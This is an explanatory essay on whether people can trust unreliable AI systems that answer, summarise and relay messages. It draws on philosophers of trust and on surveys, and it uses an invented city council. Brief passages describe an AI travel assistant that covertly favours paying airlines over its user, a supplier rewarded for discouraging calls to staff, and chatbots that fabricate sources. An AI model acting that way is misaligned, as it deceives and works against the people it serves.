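# Trusting an AI that is not reliable: how to assess AI systems that carry information between people

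## What trust, reliance and reliability mean when an AI carries information

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to text. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, and companies have also built them into search engines, phones and office software. A growing share of what people learn from one another passes through these systems. People ask a chatbot a question instead of opening a web page, read a summary instead of the report, or send an email that a program drafted. The systems make mistakes, and a mistake often reads as smoothly as a correct answer.

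Can people trust an AI system that carries information between them when it is not reliable, and how should an assessor evaluate it? The assessor is whoever must judge whether and how far to rely on the system, such as a hospital manager, an editor or a council officer with a contract to sign. Before measuring anything, the assessor needs to understand what role the system plays between people, and to distinguish trust, reliance and reliability, which people often confuse in everyday speech.

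### What an AI does between people

Communication researchers call exchanges AI-mediated communication when an AI system helps produce or transform the messages people send each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) traces this definition to work by Hancock and colleagues in 2020. An AI system answering a question is a borderline case, because nobody wrote the answer for the person who asked. It still belongs here because the answer takes the place of pages that other people wrote.

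| Role | What the system does | What a correct result must match |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Replies to a question | The facts |
| Summarising | Shortens a text for a reader | The full text, in what matters to that reader |
| Drafting | Writes something for a person to send | What the sender wants to say |
| Translating | Puts a text into another language | The original |
| Relaying | Carries a message from one person to another, often rewording it | What the sender meant, including the position taken |

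We separate the roles because they are judged against different standards, shown in the right-hand column. Answering is the only role an assessor can judge by checking the facts alone. The standard for the others is a text or a person's intention, so a result can be wrong even if every sentence in it is true. Success in these roles is called fidelity, the degree to which what reaches the recipient is what the sender meant.

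*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) distinguishes co-authors from faithful intermediaries and classifies existing collaborative writing systems as co-authors. Such systems can affect how much people trust each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* describes an experiment by Hohenstein and Jung in which ready-made replies from an AI changed how people wrote and increased their trust in the person they were communicating with, possibly because the suggestions used warmer language.

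Relaying can fail more drastically by reversing the sender's opinion. *Stance Drift* (2026) describes a sender who agrees that "the use of AI should be abandoned" but whose message expresses the opposite view after a chain of AI processing. The case is an illustration and does not show how often this happens. Checking facts would not catch the reversal, because a recipient who has only the final message cannot see that the original opinion was different.

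### When a channel becomes infrastructure

Communication infrastructure is a shared channel, such as the post or the telephone network, that many people use by default, seldom inspect and cannot easily replace. Much of this idea comes from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star. *Notes on Susan Leigh Star's The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (2020) includes her list of nine features. Infrastructure sits inside other structures and supports tasks without drawing attention until it breaks. It reaches beyond a single event or place, and the people who work with it take it for granted. It grows on top of earlier systems and inherits their limitations.

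All of this depends on who is using the machine and what they are using it for. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, argued that infrastructure emerges for particular people in practice, as part of what they are doing. The same chatbot can be a toy for one person and the only way for another to reach an office that has closed its phone line.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) is subtitled "From standalone tools to information infrastructure", and its survey supports much of that claim. YouGov questioned 18,921 people in nine countries in August and September 2026, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). In the six countries with earlier data, 51% now deliberately use generative AI at least once a week, up from 34% a year before. Even more people encounter AI through search engines, where they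 don't have to choose to use it. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), by Simon, one of the report's co-authors, states that 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine in the past week.

In a February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries above search results, and that another 10% were not sure whether they did. The 10% is perhaps more telling, because people who cannot tell whether they have used a channel are not inspecting it.

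The case is weaker on replacement. ECO notes that users of generative AI report using search engines less than they did, but search engines and web pages are still available. For most people, AI is becoming infrastructure but is not yet fully so.

One feature on Star's list, that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks, fits AI badly. Users soon notice a power cut or an offline chatbot, but if a chatbot gives them the wrong date for a deadline, they may not find out until weeks later, or ever. Even for older technology, *Now You See It* (2021) questions how much breakdowns teach people about infrastructure, and draws attention to the constant work of maintenance and repair. The people who do that work know about faults that users never encounter. Someone therefore has to look for an AI system's failures rather than wait for them to become visible.

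### Reliability, reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliability is how often a system gives a correct result on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. An alarm clock that rings on time on 99 mornings out of 100 is reliable at waking people, as long as someone winds it. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines reliability similarly, as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A chatbot's reliability can only be stated for a particular task and conditions, which is easy to forget because it accepts questions about anything. It might be right nearly every time about capital cities and far less often about parking rules in one town.

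People rely on a system when they act or form beliefs based on its output, whatever they think of it. An official who reads only the summary of a letter relies on the summary, even if she tells her colleagues that the summaries are poor. Some writers include expectation in the definition. For example, an article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, describes relying on something as predicting that it will do what one expects. The first definition is more useful to an assessor because the harm comes from what people do with a wrong answer, whether or not they expected it to be right.

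The survey evidence fits the thinner sense too. Simon reports that 64% gave a faster and easier answer as a main reason for using AI, while 21% said they got more reliable information from it than from other sources. People rely on these systems largely because they are convenient. Yet 75% of those who had used AI for factual questions said they trusted the answers. By "trust" they may have meant little more than believing what they had just read, and we cannot tell from a survey question like this whether they meant more.

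Philosophers usually mean more by trust than reliance. The article in The Conversation illustrates the difference with a bed of prizewinning tulips. If the owner goes on holiday and the automatic sprinkler fails to come on, she may be disappointed, but it would make no sense for her to feel betrayed. If her friend Roxy had agreed to water the tulips and carelessly let them die, it would make sense. The tulips die in both cases, but the owner was counting on something different in each. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) sums up the common ground in the philosophical literature as the view that trust is reliance plus some "extra factor". Accounts differ on what that factor is, and candidates include goodwill, a commitment and a readiness to stop checking.

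Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of those behind it, that would justify trusting it. A neighbour who keeps her promises and knows how much water tulips need is trustworthy about tulips, even if nobody has ever asked her to look after any. Plenty of people trust a charming swindler, but he is not trustworthy. Trustworthiness also depends on the task. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* points out that one may trust a neighbour to water a plant but not to look after one's daughter.

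### "Trustworthy" in policy documents

Writers of standards and policy use "trustworthy" more broadly than this, and an assessor who reads tenders and sales brochures will probably see the broader use first. ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Reliability is one of fifteen characteristics that the notes to the definition give as examples. Others include accuracy, privacy, security and usability, and which ones matter depends on the product and its setting. The term applies to data and organisations as well as products. "Verifiable" covers what people can measure or can demonstrate with objective evidence.

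An unreliable AI can meet this definition because it ties trustworthiness to expectations, which can be modest. On a literal reading, a system is trustworthy if everyone concerned expects it to be wrong one time in ten, has arranged their work accordingly, and can confirm by measurement that it is wrong no more often than that. A philosopher who thinks that trust needs goodwill or a commitment would answer that these people are merely relying on a machine whose faults they know.

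The definition also makes checking part of trustworthiness, whereas many philosophers see checking as a threat to trust. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone trusts a driver to go straight home from work but then secretly follows the car the whole way, and so no longer seems to trust the driver. The conflict is smaller than it looks because different people can do the checking and the trusting. For example, an assessor can test a system thoroughly on behalf of thousands of other people.

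The European Union uses "trustworthy" even more broadly. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by a European Commission expert group, states that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. It sets seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; fairness and non-discrimination; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Reliability is one part of technical robustness.

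The EU's AI Act later turned much of this into binding duties for high-risk systems. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, read the Act as replacing trustworthiness with "correct functioning", so that a system is trustworthy in a given use to the extent that it keeps meeting requirements specified in advance. That is a sensible aim for a regulator, but a supplier who calls a product trustworthy in this sense is claiming that it complies, and a buyer still has to find out how often it is right about the buyer's own affairs.

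### An invented city council

Imagine a city council with 200,000 residents and a phone line that opens only on weekdays. (All figures about the council are invented.) The council wants to buy an AI assistant for two jobs. The assistant would answer residents' questions on the council's website, such as which day recycling is collected, who can get a parking permit, and how long a tenant has to appeal against a housing decision. It would also summarise the letters that residents send, about 500 a week, so that officials can start each case by reading one paragraph instead of three pages.

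Residents who ask questions would depend on the answers, and officials would depend on the summaries. The people who write the letters would depend on the summaries most, even though they would never see them. For them the assistant is a relay as much as a summariser, because they wrote to a person and want that person to know what they meant.

Some errors do much more harm than others. If the assistant gives the wrong recycling day, a bin stays full for another week. If it tells a tenant that she has 28 days to appeal when she has 21, she may lose the appeal before anyone considers it. If its summary of a father's letter leaves out his son's wheelchair, an official may offer the family a flat up three flights of stairs, having had no reason to open the letter. Clerks make such mistakes too, so perfection is the wrong comparison. But a clerk who misremembers the deadline misleads only the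 people who reach that clerk, whereas the assistant could give the same wrong number to every tenant who asks until somebody notices.

The residents in the example have real counterparts. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (October 2026) found that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. Of those, 40% wanted to know how to register or check their registration, where to vote, or how to vote by mail. That is only about 3% of adults, but a voter who goes to the wrong polling place on the last afternoon may have no time to find the right one.

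An assessor working for the council would first settle what trust requires and whether an AI can meet those requirements. The assessor would then measure how often the assistant is right, whether letters reach officials with their meaning intact, and whether residents and staff rely on it to the right degree. The next step would be to test the system's dispositions, meaning what it would do in circumstances that may not have arisen yet, and to find out how much depends on a single provider. Only then can the council decide how far to rely on the assistant, on what conditions, and who will verify that those conditions hold.

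## Whether an AI is the kind of thing that can be trusted

The owner of the tulips could feel betrayed by her friend but only disappointed by her sprinkler. Much of the philosophy of trust starts from that difference, and many philosophers conclude from it that nobody can trust a machine. If they are right, the council should ask only whether to rely on its assistant, not whether to trust it. Other philosophers think that people trust objects all the time. The dispute matters to an assessor because the positions draw attention to different things: what the system produces, how people treat it, who made it and what it is for.

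### The case for trusting only agents

The modern discussion begins with the philosopher Annette Baier, who argued in 1986 that trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed. She held that we can rely on people without trusting them, and that we can at most rely on objects. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates the first point with a lecturer who uses a passer-by's daily walk past his door as his signal to go and teach. He has no complaint against her if she stays at home one day, but he would if she had promised to knock.

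Philosophers who accept this still disagree about what makes betrayal possible. Baier thought that trust involves counting on another person's goodwill. Karen Jones added that we expect the other person to be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Katherine Hawley's account fits this case better. She holds that to trust people is to believe that they have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it. As Viehoff (2023) points out in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, her account also explains distrust. If a plumber has agreed to come on Tuesday, but a householder makes other plans because she expects him not to turn up, she distrusts him. She neither trusts nor distrusts a plumber who never agreed to come.

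It seems that software cannot be trusted in this sense. Ryan (2020) argues this in detail in *In AI We Trust*, against the European Commission's expert group, which holds in its guidelines that the technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people behind it. He divides trust into five parts. Someone who trusts another is confident that they will do something, believes they are competent to do it, is vulnerable if they fail, may feel betrayed by that failure, and expects them to act from goodwill or a sense of obligation.

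AI can meet the confidence, competence and vulnerability conditions for trust. A tenant may be confident that the council's assistant will give her the correct appeal deadline, the assistant may usually be right, and she may lose her appeal if it is wrong. But the assistant does not care that she is relying on it, and nobody can sensibly hold it morally responsible. Ryan concludes that AI cannot betray anyone or have the motives that trust requires.

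That leaves prediction, which some theorists call "rational trust" and Ryan calls reliance. He supports this distinction with Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it without trusting him. Ryan wants people to say "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI", partly because he fears that talk of trusting machines lets companies shift responsibility for failures onto their products.

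The lack of betrayal when a machine fails may prove less than Ryan supposes, because trust between people can also fail without betrayal. Viehoff describes trusting a student to attend an online office hour. When the student does not appear, he feels slightly annoyed, but "betrayal" would be far too strong a word. A defender of Ryan could answer that the teacher can still blame the student, but could not blame a lift for breaking down. That seems right, but the argument then depends on blame, and it is not obvious that we need to be able to blame a source of information in order to trust it.

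### Pritchard's teacher and the belief condition

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, proposes a modest condition for deserving the kind of trust we place in people, without choosing between goodwill and commitment. Any informant must present information that she believes to be true. A liar fails this condition even if she has the facts wrong and so tells the truth by accident.

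Pritchard's harder case is a creationist schoolteacher whose job requires her to teach evolution. He borrows the example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who used it to make a different point. The teacher does her job very well and hides her own view from pupils and colleagues. What she says in class is accurate, and she knows that the experts accept it. She may not be lying, since a teacher's professional statements need not express her beliefs. Pritchard agrees that her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them. But he asks us to imagine a pupil who was raised as a creationist, gave up that belief because of her lessons, and later discovers that she didn't believe what she taught. He expects that pupil to feel betrayed, and concludes that the teacher was not trustworthy.

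The example is useful because it holds accuracy fixed. The teacher's lessons would be just as correct if she believed them, so whatever she lacks is something other than reliability.

Pritchard's verdict is still open to doubt. O'Neill's patient trusts a doctor for her professionalism, and a pupil might likewise trust a teacher to teach what the science supports, as this teacher did. Pritchard anticipates part of this reply, arguing that even Hawley's account would plausibly require informants to believe what they say, because they commit themselves to the truth of what they assert. This argument is convincing for a friend giving advice, but less convincing for people who speak for an institution. For example, residents can reasonably trust a council clerk to read out the official flood forecast correctly even if she privately doubts it.

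The condition also needs adjusting for an AI that carries other people's messages. A court interpreter has to believe that her words mean what the witness's words meant, but she does not have to believe the witness. When the council's assistant summarises a father's letter, the relevant belief would likewise be that the summary matches the letter, whether or not the father has his facts right.

Pritchard's argument also needs the premise that generative AI believes nothing. He holds that training on enormous amounts of human writing makes these systems good at imitating thought but gives them no understanding of the language they produce. Something that does not understand a statement can neither believe nor disbelieve it. In this respect a chatbot is more like a thermometer than a liar, because a liar has beliefs to misrepresent. Pritchard thinks people who treat a chatbot as an informant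 have succumbed to the "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot, in which humanlike output leads users to believe that a program thinks.

His most vivid evidence is that a system may describe an image correctly, then fail badly when a few pixels change, even though the two images look identical to a human. He takes this to show that the system was only predicting how people would describe the picture and never saw what was in it.

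Pritchard acknowledges some dissent from what he calls a general consensus that generative AI lacks understanding. Whether the dissenters are right depends partly on what a belief is, which philosophers have never agreed on. Functionalists identify a belief by what it does, such as guiding action and combining with other beliefs to produce new ones. On their view, a system has beliefs if it has internal states that do these things, however it acquired them. Interpretationists hold that something has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is the best way to explain and predict what it does. That may well be the best way to predict what a chatbot will do in a long conversation, though it is unnecessary for a thermometer. Philosophers who think that belief requires consciousness will object that a system could pass either test without having beliefs.

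Pritchard's evidence does not settle which of these views is right. Children also learn to speak partly by imitation, so learning by imitation does not by itself rule out understanding. The altered pictures show that the system processes images very differently from a person, but it might still have beliefs, even if they are strange and easily disrupted. Pritchard needs an account of what understanding is to show that a system with a different mechanism lacks it, and he mostly refers readers to other work for that account. His premise may be true, but an assessor should treat it as disputed.

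Rejecting the premise would not be enough to show that AI can be trusted. Pritchard presents belief as a minimum, and illustrates what else we expect with a car salesman who says nothing false but lets a customer keep thinking that a bad car is good. Someone who proved that chatbots have beliefs would still have to show that they do not mislead people in this way. Pritchard also denies that generative AI deserves even the thinner trust that people place in a parachute, because it could too easily be wrong. That objection is about performance and would apply whether or not AI had beliefs.

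### The climber's rope

Nguyen thinks that the focus on agents has obscured another form of trust, which he illustrates with climbing. A beginner may know that modern ropes do not break in normal use and still worry about the rope halfway up a wall. The beginner relies on the rope to stay alive but does not yet trust it. In one training method, climbers jump off just above their last anchor point until falling bores them, then climb a little higher and repeat. Experienced climbers trust the rope because they have stopped thinking about it, so they can think about the climb.

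On this account, trusting something to do a job means having an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. Trusting a source of information on some subject means having this attitude toward the information it provides on that subject. The attitude combines a disposition to accept the source's output immediately with a disposition to deflect doubts about doing so. It comes in degrees, and strong enough evidence can overcome it. Distrust is the habit of actively questioning. A person can also be in a neutral state between the two, questioning or not depending on the situation. Nguyen trusts the pavement, distrusts icy ground, and is neutral about an average hiking path.

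Nguyen trusts his phone's calendar in this way. He treats its alerts as instructions about where to go, and if there are none, he assumes he has no appointments. He uses such cases to explain why an object's failure can feel like betrayal. He is annoyed if a bookshelf collapses, but he reacts more sharply if his car's steering fails, because the car had become part of how he acts. He compares the feeling to being let down by one's own memory.

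Nguyen admits that many philosophers find it odd to speak of betrayal by a rope or by the ground. He answers that even if "betrayal" is a metaphor, the attitude is real and goes beyond reliance. The people of Königsberg are said to have timed part of their day by Immanuel Kant's regular walk, a more awkward case for Nguyen. Viehoff observes that on Nguyen's account they trusted Kant once they stopped checking whether he would appear, although he had promised them nothing. Baier would call this mere reliance. Nguyen can accept the result because he means his account to describe one form of trust, alongside those that involve agents.

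Nguyen's example of a memory researcher is the most useful part of his account for an assessor. She studies how memory fails and knows that hers is fallible, yet she acts without hesitation on what she remembers about breakfast or her next doctor's appointment. Nguyen says that she still trusts her memory, because she questions it in general but never in a particular case. Similarly, an official at the council may tell everyone that AI makes mistakes and still never think of opening a letter to check the assistant's summary. In a survey, she might sincerely say that she doesn't trust AI.

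An unquestioning attitude can be a mistake. Nguyen describes a technological gullibility, in which people build every new device into their lives before considering what it will change. An assessor can use his account to determine whether people trust a system, but not whether they should.

### Why it may help to be able to distrust a machine

Viehoff treats the dispute as a choice about which concept of trust is best to have. He compares concepts that apply only to agents with broader ones by whether they separate trust from reliance, help explain cooperation, make sense of how people feel when trust fails, and account for distrust. He finds neither kind clearly better, as long as everyone knows which concept they are using.

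People often don't notice when they move from one sense of trust to another, and Ryan's fear about companies is most convincing in these cases. Someone might speak of trusting a chatbot in Nguyen's sense, then assume that it means well or shares the blame when things go wrong. Viehoff accepts that this could happen, but he cites research in which people who rated the trustworthiness of AI were no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible.

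Viehoff's main reply is that a concept of trust that applies only to agents also limits distrust to agents. The most anyone could then do about a machine is decline to rely on it, and for many people that is not a real option. If the council closed its phone line, a resident without other help would have to use the assistant whatever she thought of it. He argues that people in this position need to be able to distrust a system while they use it, which means watching it closely and perhaps resenting it. Expressing that distrust publicly may also put pressure on the system's designers to do better.

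Ryan allows trust in companies and their staff, so he could answer that the resident can distrust the supplier and simply call the assistant unreliable. That captures most of what she wants to say, but it doesn't quite fit if the supplier is honest and competent and the assistant still gets parking rules wrong. Viehoff concedes that the effects of adopting either concept are hard to predict. His argument gives a reason to keep applying the word "distrust" to machines, but it is weaker evidence about what trust is.

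### The people behind the machine

Trust in an object may really be trust in whoever made it and looks after it, a view that Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, attributes to Gloria Origgi. On this view, someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse is trusting the people who built it and the officials responsible for maintaining it. Ryan similarly says that users of the auction site eBay rely on the website and its algorithms but can trust only the company and the people who work there.

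The view is attractive because it preserves the idea that trust applies only to agents, explains why people get angry with manufacturers, and keeps responsibility with those who can bear it.

Nickel objects that explaining trust in a device as trust in its makers misidentifies what people are counting on. When he turns the key in his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire. Honda's employees made the car, but they do not fire its ignition. Nickel's principle is that a person can trust something to perform in a certain way only if that person, or someone they care about, could rely on it to perform in that way. Since he does not rely on the employees to start his car, he concludes that he is trusting the car to start, not them to start it.

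Nguyen reaches a similar conclusion using the example of an old climbing rope. The manufacturer may have had excellent intentions, but a climber needs to know whether the rope is still sound after years of use. Nguyen adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often do not understand how their own products work, so trust in the makers cannot fully account for trust in those systems.

These objections show that trust in a product does not always go with trust in its makers, but not that an assessor can ignore the makers. AI differs from ropes and older cars because the company that runs an AI service can alter it after the customer has tested it, whereas a rope that has left the factory changes only through wear. Nguyen notes that Google can likewise alter its search engine without users knowing. The bridge may therefore be a better comparison for the council than the rope, because somebody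 has to keep maintaining a bridge.

### Trust based on what a system is for

Nickel's own account gives a way to judge a machine without attributing goodwill to it. He holds that people who trust an artefact think both that it is worth relying on and that they are entitled to rely on it. The entitlement rests mainly on the artefact's function, meaning what people created it to do and probably advertised and sold it to do. In his example, a coin's function is to be accepted as money, so a gambler may reasonably be annoyed if a vending machine fails to recognise his coin, but he has no right to be angry with the coin for landing on tails when he bet on heads.

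This "ought" is weaker than a moral duty. When a word processor fails to save a document, the user can say that the program was supposed to save it, without accusing the program of wrongdoing. Nickel argues that people have this attitude towards technology and that it explains their anger better than a failed prediction would, but he does not try to show that the attitude is ultimately legitimate.

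According to Viehoff's summary, Nickel later developed a related account for medical AI, in which a person trusts a system by giving it discretion over something of value and expecting it to serve a defined purpose. If the system fails, the designer is to blame. Viehoff leans towards moderate accounts like this one because they allow people to trust machines while still demanding that the machines do their job.

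The idea of discretion suits a system that summarises. The council's assistant has to leave out most of the three-page letter to shorten it to a paragraph, and nobody at the council chooses which parts to leave out.

It is hard to say what a chatbot's function is. A coin has a settled use, but people use the same language model to write poems, plan holidays and answer questions about housing law. Pritchard suggests that when these systems make things up, they reveal a defective standard for a good answer, one that puts other qualities ahead of accuracy. If a system's function were only to produce plausible replies, a fluent false answer would count as success. A buyer can avoid this problem by defining the function. The council could specify that the assistant must give the current deadline or refer the resident to staff, and that a summary must keep every request and every fact about health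 or disability.

Once the council has divided the job up like this, it no longer needs a single verdict on whether to trust the assistant. Ryan and Nguyen disagree about machines but agree that trust comes in degrees. The assistant might deserve a good deal of confidence about recycling days and none about which parts of a letter matter.

### What the assessor should examine

The positions lead to different questions about the same assistant.

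| If trust depends on | The assessor examines | For example, at the council |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill, commitment or responsibility, so that people can only rely on AI (Ryan) | The output | How often does the assistant give the right deadline? |
| An informant who believes what it says (Pritchard) | The output and any independent support for it | Can a resident check the answer against the published rule? |
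| An unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | The user's attitude | Do officials ever open a letter because they doubt its summary? |
| The people behind the system (Origgi's view, as Nickel reports it) | The maker and operator | Who would correct a wrong deadline, and how soon? |
| What the system is for (Nickel) | The function | Does the contract say what a summary must keep? |

Pritchard's row includes independent support because he accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they check its answers properly. He denies that those answers are enough on their own.

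The council can ask all five questions without deciding which philosopher is right, but it needs to be careful with the word "trust" in its own documents. If the assessor reports that the assistant is "trustworthy", a councillor may think that staff can stop checking it, and a resident may think that it is on her side. It would be safer for the assessor to name the task, state what the assistant has to get right, and say who checks it.

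## Whether trust requires reliability, and how much

Philosophers disagree about whether trust needs goodwill, belief or a commitment, but they mostly agree that it involves relying on something. Even so, whether an AI deserves trust may not depend only on how often it is right. It might be right almost all the time and still not deserve trust, or be wrong quite often and still deserve trust for part of what it does.

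### A parachute that nearly fails

Pritchard grants that generative AI is reliable, in the sense that it gives accurate results with high probability. He argues that it is still untrustworthy, because relying on something makes sense only if the outcome is safe, meaning that it could not easily have failed to happen. Someone watching television in a penthouse and someone hanging from its balcony may both avoid falling to the street, but the second would fall if one hand slipped.

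His main example is a parachute that opens on 99% of jumps but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail every time someone pulls the cord. He expects nobody to trust it. He adds that skydivers carry a reserve parachute, even though the main one rarely fails, because two parachutes could not easily both fail.

The example mixes how probable failure is with how easily it could happen. A 1% chance of death is far too high for most people, whether or not a flaw makes every jump a close call. The reserve parachute also lowers the risk. If each parachute fails once in 100 jumps, independently of the other, both fail only once in 10,000. To see whether safety matters in its own right, we need a case in which error is extremely improbable and yet could easily happen.

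Pritchard describes someone who concludes that her lottery ticket has lost simply because the odds against it are so long. She is almost certainly right, but he holds that she doesn't know it, since only a few balls would have to fall differently for her to be wrong. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know, because the paper takes great care to print it correctly. The chance of a misprint may well be higher than the chance of winning, so probability alone cannot explain the difference.

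This is good evidence that knowledge requires safety, but weaker evidence about what people should do. The ticket holder would be sensible to plan next month's spending as if she had lost. She would be foolish to tear up the ticket, but the stakes are enough to explain why, since she would gain nothing and might lose a fortune. An assessor has to decide what people may do based on an answer, and much of that decision depends on the odds and the stakes.

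Pritchard argues that generative AI is unsafe because it tends to make things up, including sources that do not exist. He thinks these errors differ from those of human experts. A confused expert is at least trying to get the facts right, and a liar would probably stick to the story when challenged, whereas a chatbot usually withdraws a false statement at once. He describes this as "epistemic indifference", a term he borrows from Johan Fredrikzon. Training on human writing makes an accurate answer the default, but a system that is indifferent to truth can easily produce a false one, often where nobody would expect it.

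The quick withdrawals prove less than he suggests. If a chatbot withdraws false answers more readily than true ones, it is somewhat sensitive to the difference, which is hard to reconcile with indifference to the truth. His point stands only if it withdraws true answers just as readily.

The conclusion may not extend to every answer, because fabricated answers show only that some of a chatbot's answers could easily have been wrong. Its answer about the French capital is probably secure, while its answer about parking permits in one town might change if the resident worded the question differently. Pritchard could reply that the resident cannot tell which answers are fragile, so for her any of them could easily be wrong. That reply is strong, but it would lose its force if something warned her about the fragile answers.

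### The reliabilist answer

Reliabilists think that a source's tendency to be right can be enough to justify believing it. In the philosopher Alvin Goldman's version of the theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. He compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine can make a good cup by luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's will be good too.

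Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. Nobody can follow what a large simulation does, because the computer generates and discards steps too fast for a person to see, and even someone who could see them all wouldn't have time to check them. If scientists had to survey every step, they could never justifiably believe a result. Under computational reliabilism, they can justifiably believe it if a reliable simulation produced it.

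That leaves the problem of showing that the simulation is reliable, for which Durán and Formanek propose four kinds of evidence:

- Verification and validation. Verification establishes that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for results that several quite different models share. In their example, researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other divided the population into a grid of cells.
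- The history of similar methods, including their failures.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because one expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

They are stricter than Goldman, because they also want researchers to have reasons to think these methods are themselves reliable. A simulation that depends on random numbers, for example, is no more reliable than the program that generates them. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

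Some of this evidence is harder to get for a chatbot. Nobody has written a mathematical model of a council's housing rules for the chatbot to solve, so an assessor cannot verify it in the strict sense. The assessor can still validate it by comparing its answers with the published rules. A history of good performance also counts as evidence, provided that the supplier has not changed the system since.

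None of this requires anyone to explain how the system reaches its answers. Durán and Pozzi treat transparency, which does require such an explanation, as the main rival way to establish reliability. Philosophers have also argued about whether trust requires one. Baron holds that people can appropriately trust AI that nobody can explain if they have sound inductive evidence about it, and Fan replies that its opacity rules this out. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

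Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and defines reliability as a propensity to be right usually over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. This brings his notion of reliability closer to Pritchard's notion of safety than the two labels suggest. A parachute that nearly jams on every jump would presumably jam more often in damp weather or after careless packing. If the range of cases includes such conditions, its propensity to open is well below 99%. Pritchard doubts that reliability guarantees safety, however it is defined, and the lottery example supports him, because the prediction "my ticket has lost" would be highly reliable under almost any conditions without being safe. For most practical purposes, though, an assessor who varies the wording of questions and the circumstances behind them is testing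 for both reliability and safety.

Durán also warns against accepting a high score as proof of reliability. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built a program that sorted ID photos into criminals and non-criminals by their facial features. They used about 1,850 photos, of which about 1,120 showed people without convictions. The program scored 0.954 on a standard measure. Durán takes this to mean that it was right about 95% of the time, but the score is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the program, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised its training photos.

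Durán still denies that anyone would be justified in believing a man is a criminal because of his face, however well the program sorts photos. Developers can produce a high score by choosing the data and adjusting the settings, so he also wants support from outside the program, such as scientific standards, expertise in the subject and scrutiny by other researchers.

This is awkward because Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that is right most of the time, and this one apparently was. The best reply is that the score describes only one collection of photos, and Durán himself doubts that it would hold for a larger and more varied set. A council could likewise mistake a narrow test score for reliability if its supplier reported 95% accuracy on questions that the supplier's own staff had written from last year's website.

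### Competence in whose interest

A system can also be good at its job while serving somebody other than the user. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, describe a person who thinks of her AI assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access to her. Every booking may still be valid and have the right dates.

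Manzini and most of her co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the rest at Google Research, so they were writing about their own industry. They argue that justified trust requires both competence and alignment. The assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do, and it must fit the user's values and interests. Its developers must have the skill to build such an assistant, and the motives and commitments to do so. Alignment can also fail by accident. In another of their examples, a developer trains a medical assistant on an online forum where laypeople discuss their illnesses, and the assistant gives convincing advice that no doctor would endorse.

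Alignment is arguably just reliability at a better-described task. If the task is to find the holiday that suits the user best, the travel assistant is unreliable, and a good test would show it. But the tester has to know what to include. In an invented example, the council pays its supplier a bonus for each conversation that ends without a call to staff. The supplier would then profit from an assistant that discourages residents from calling, and testing its answers against the published rules would not reveal the problem.

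Because users know much less about an assistant than its developers do, Manzini and colleagues want evidence from the assistant's design, the company's practices and third-party oversight. They also distinguish trust from confidence. A patient may know nothing about a surgeon's motives and still be confident of good care because of professional norms, certification and the law. Similarly, the council can't know its supplier's motives, but it can read the payment terms and insist on an outside audit. Manzini and colleagues regard such evidence as a signal of trustworthiness, but never as full proof.

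### Trust without a track record

People often trust each other before they have any evidence of reliability. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, imagine someone who asks their partner for a haircut, although the partner has never cut hair. It makes little sense to call the partner reliable at haircuts. But the partner will work carefully, out of respect for how the other person would feel about carelessness, and that can be reason enough to trust them. Dorsch and Deroy see trust as society's way of coping when nobody knows how reliable a person is at a task. It tends to work because good people usually do their best, and their best is often acceptable.

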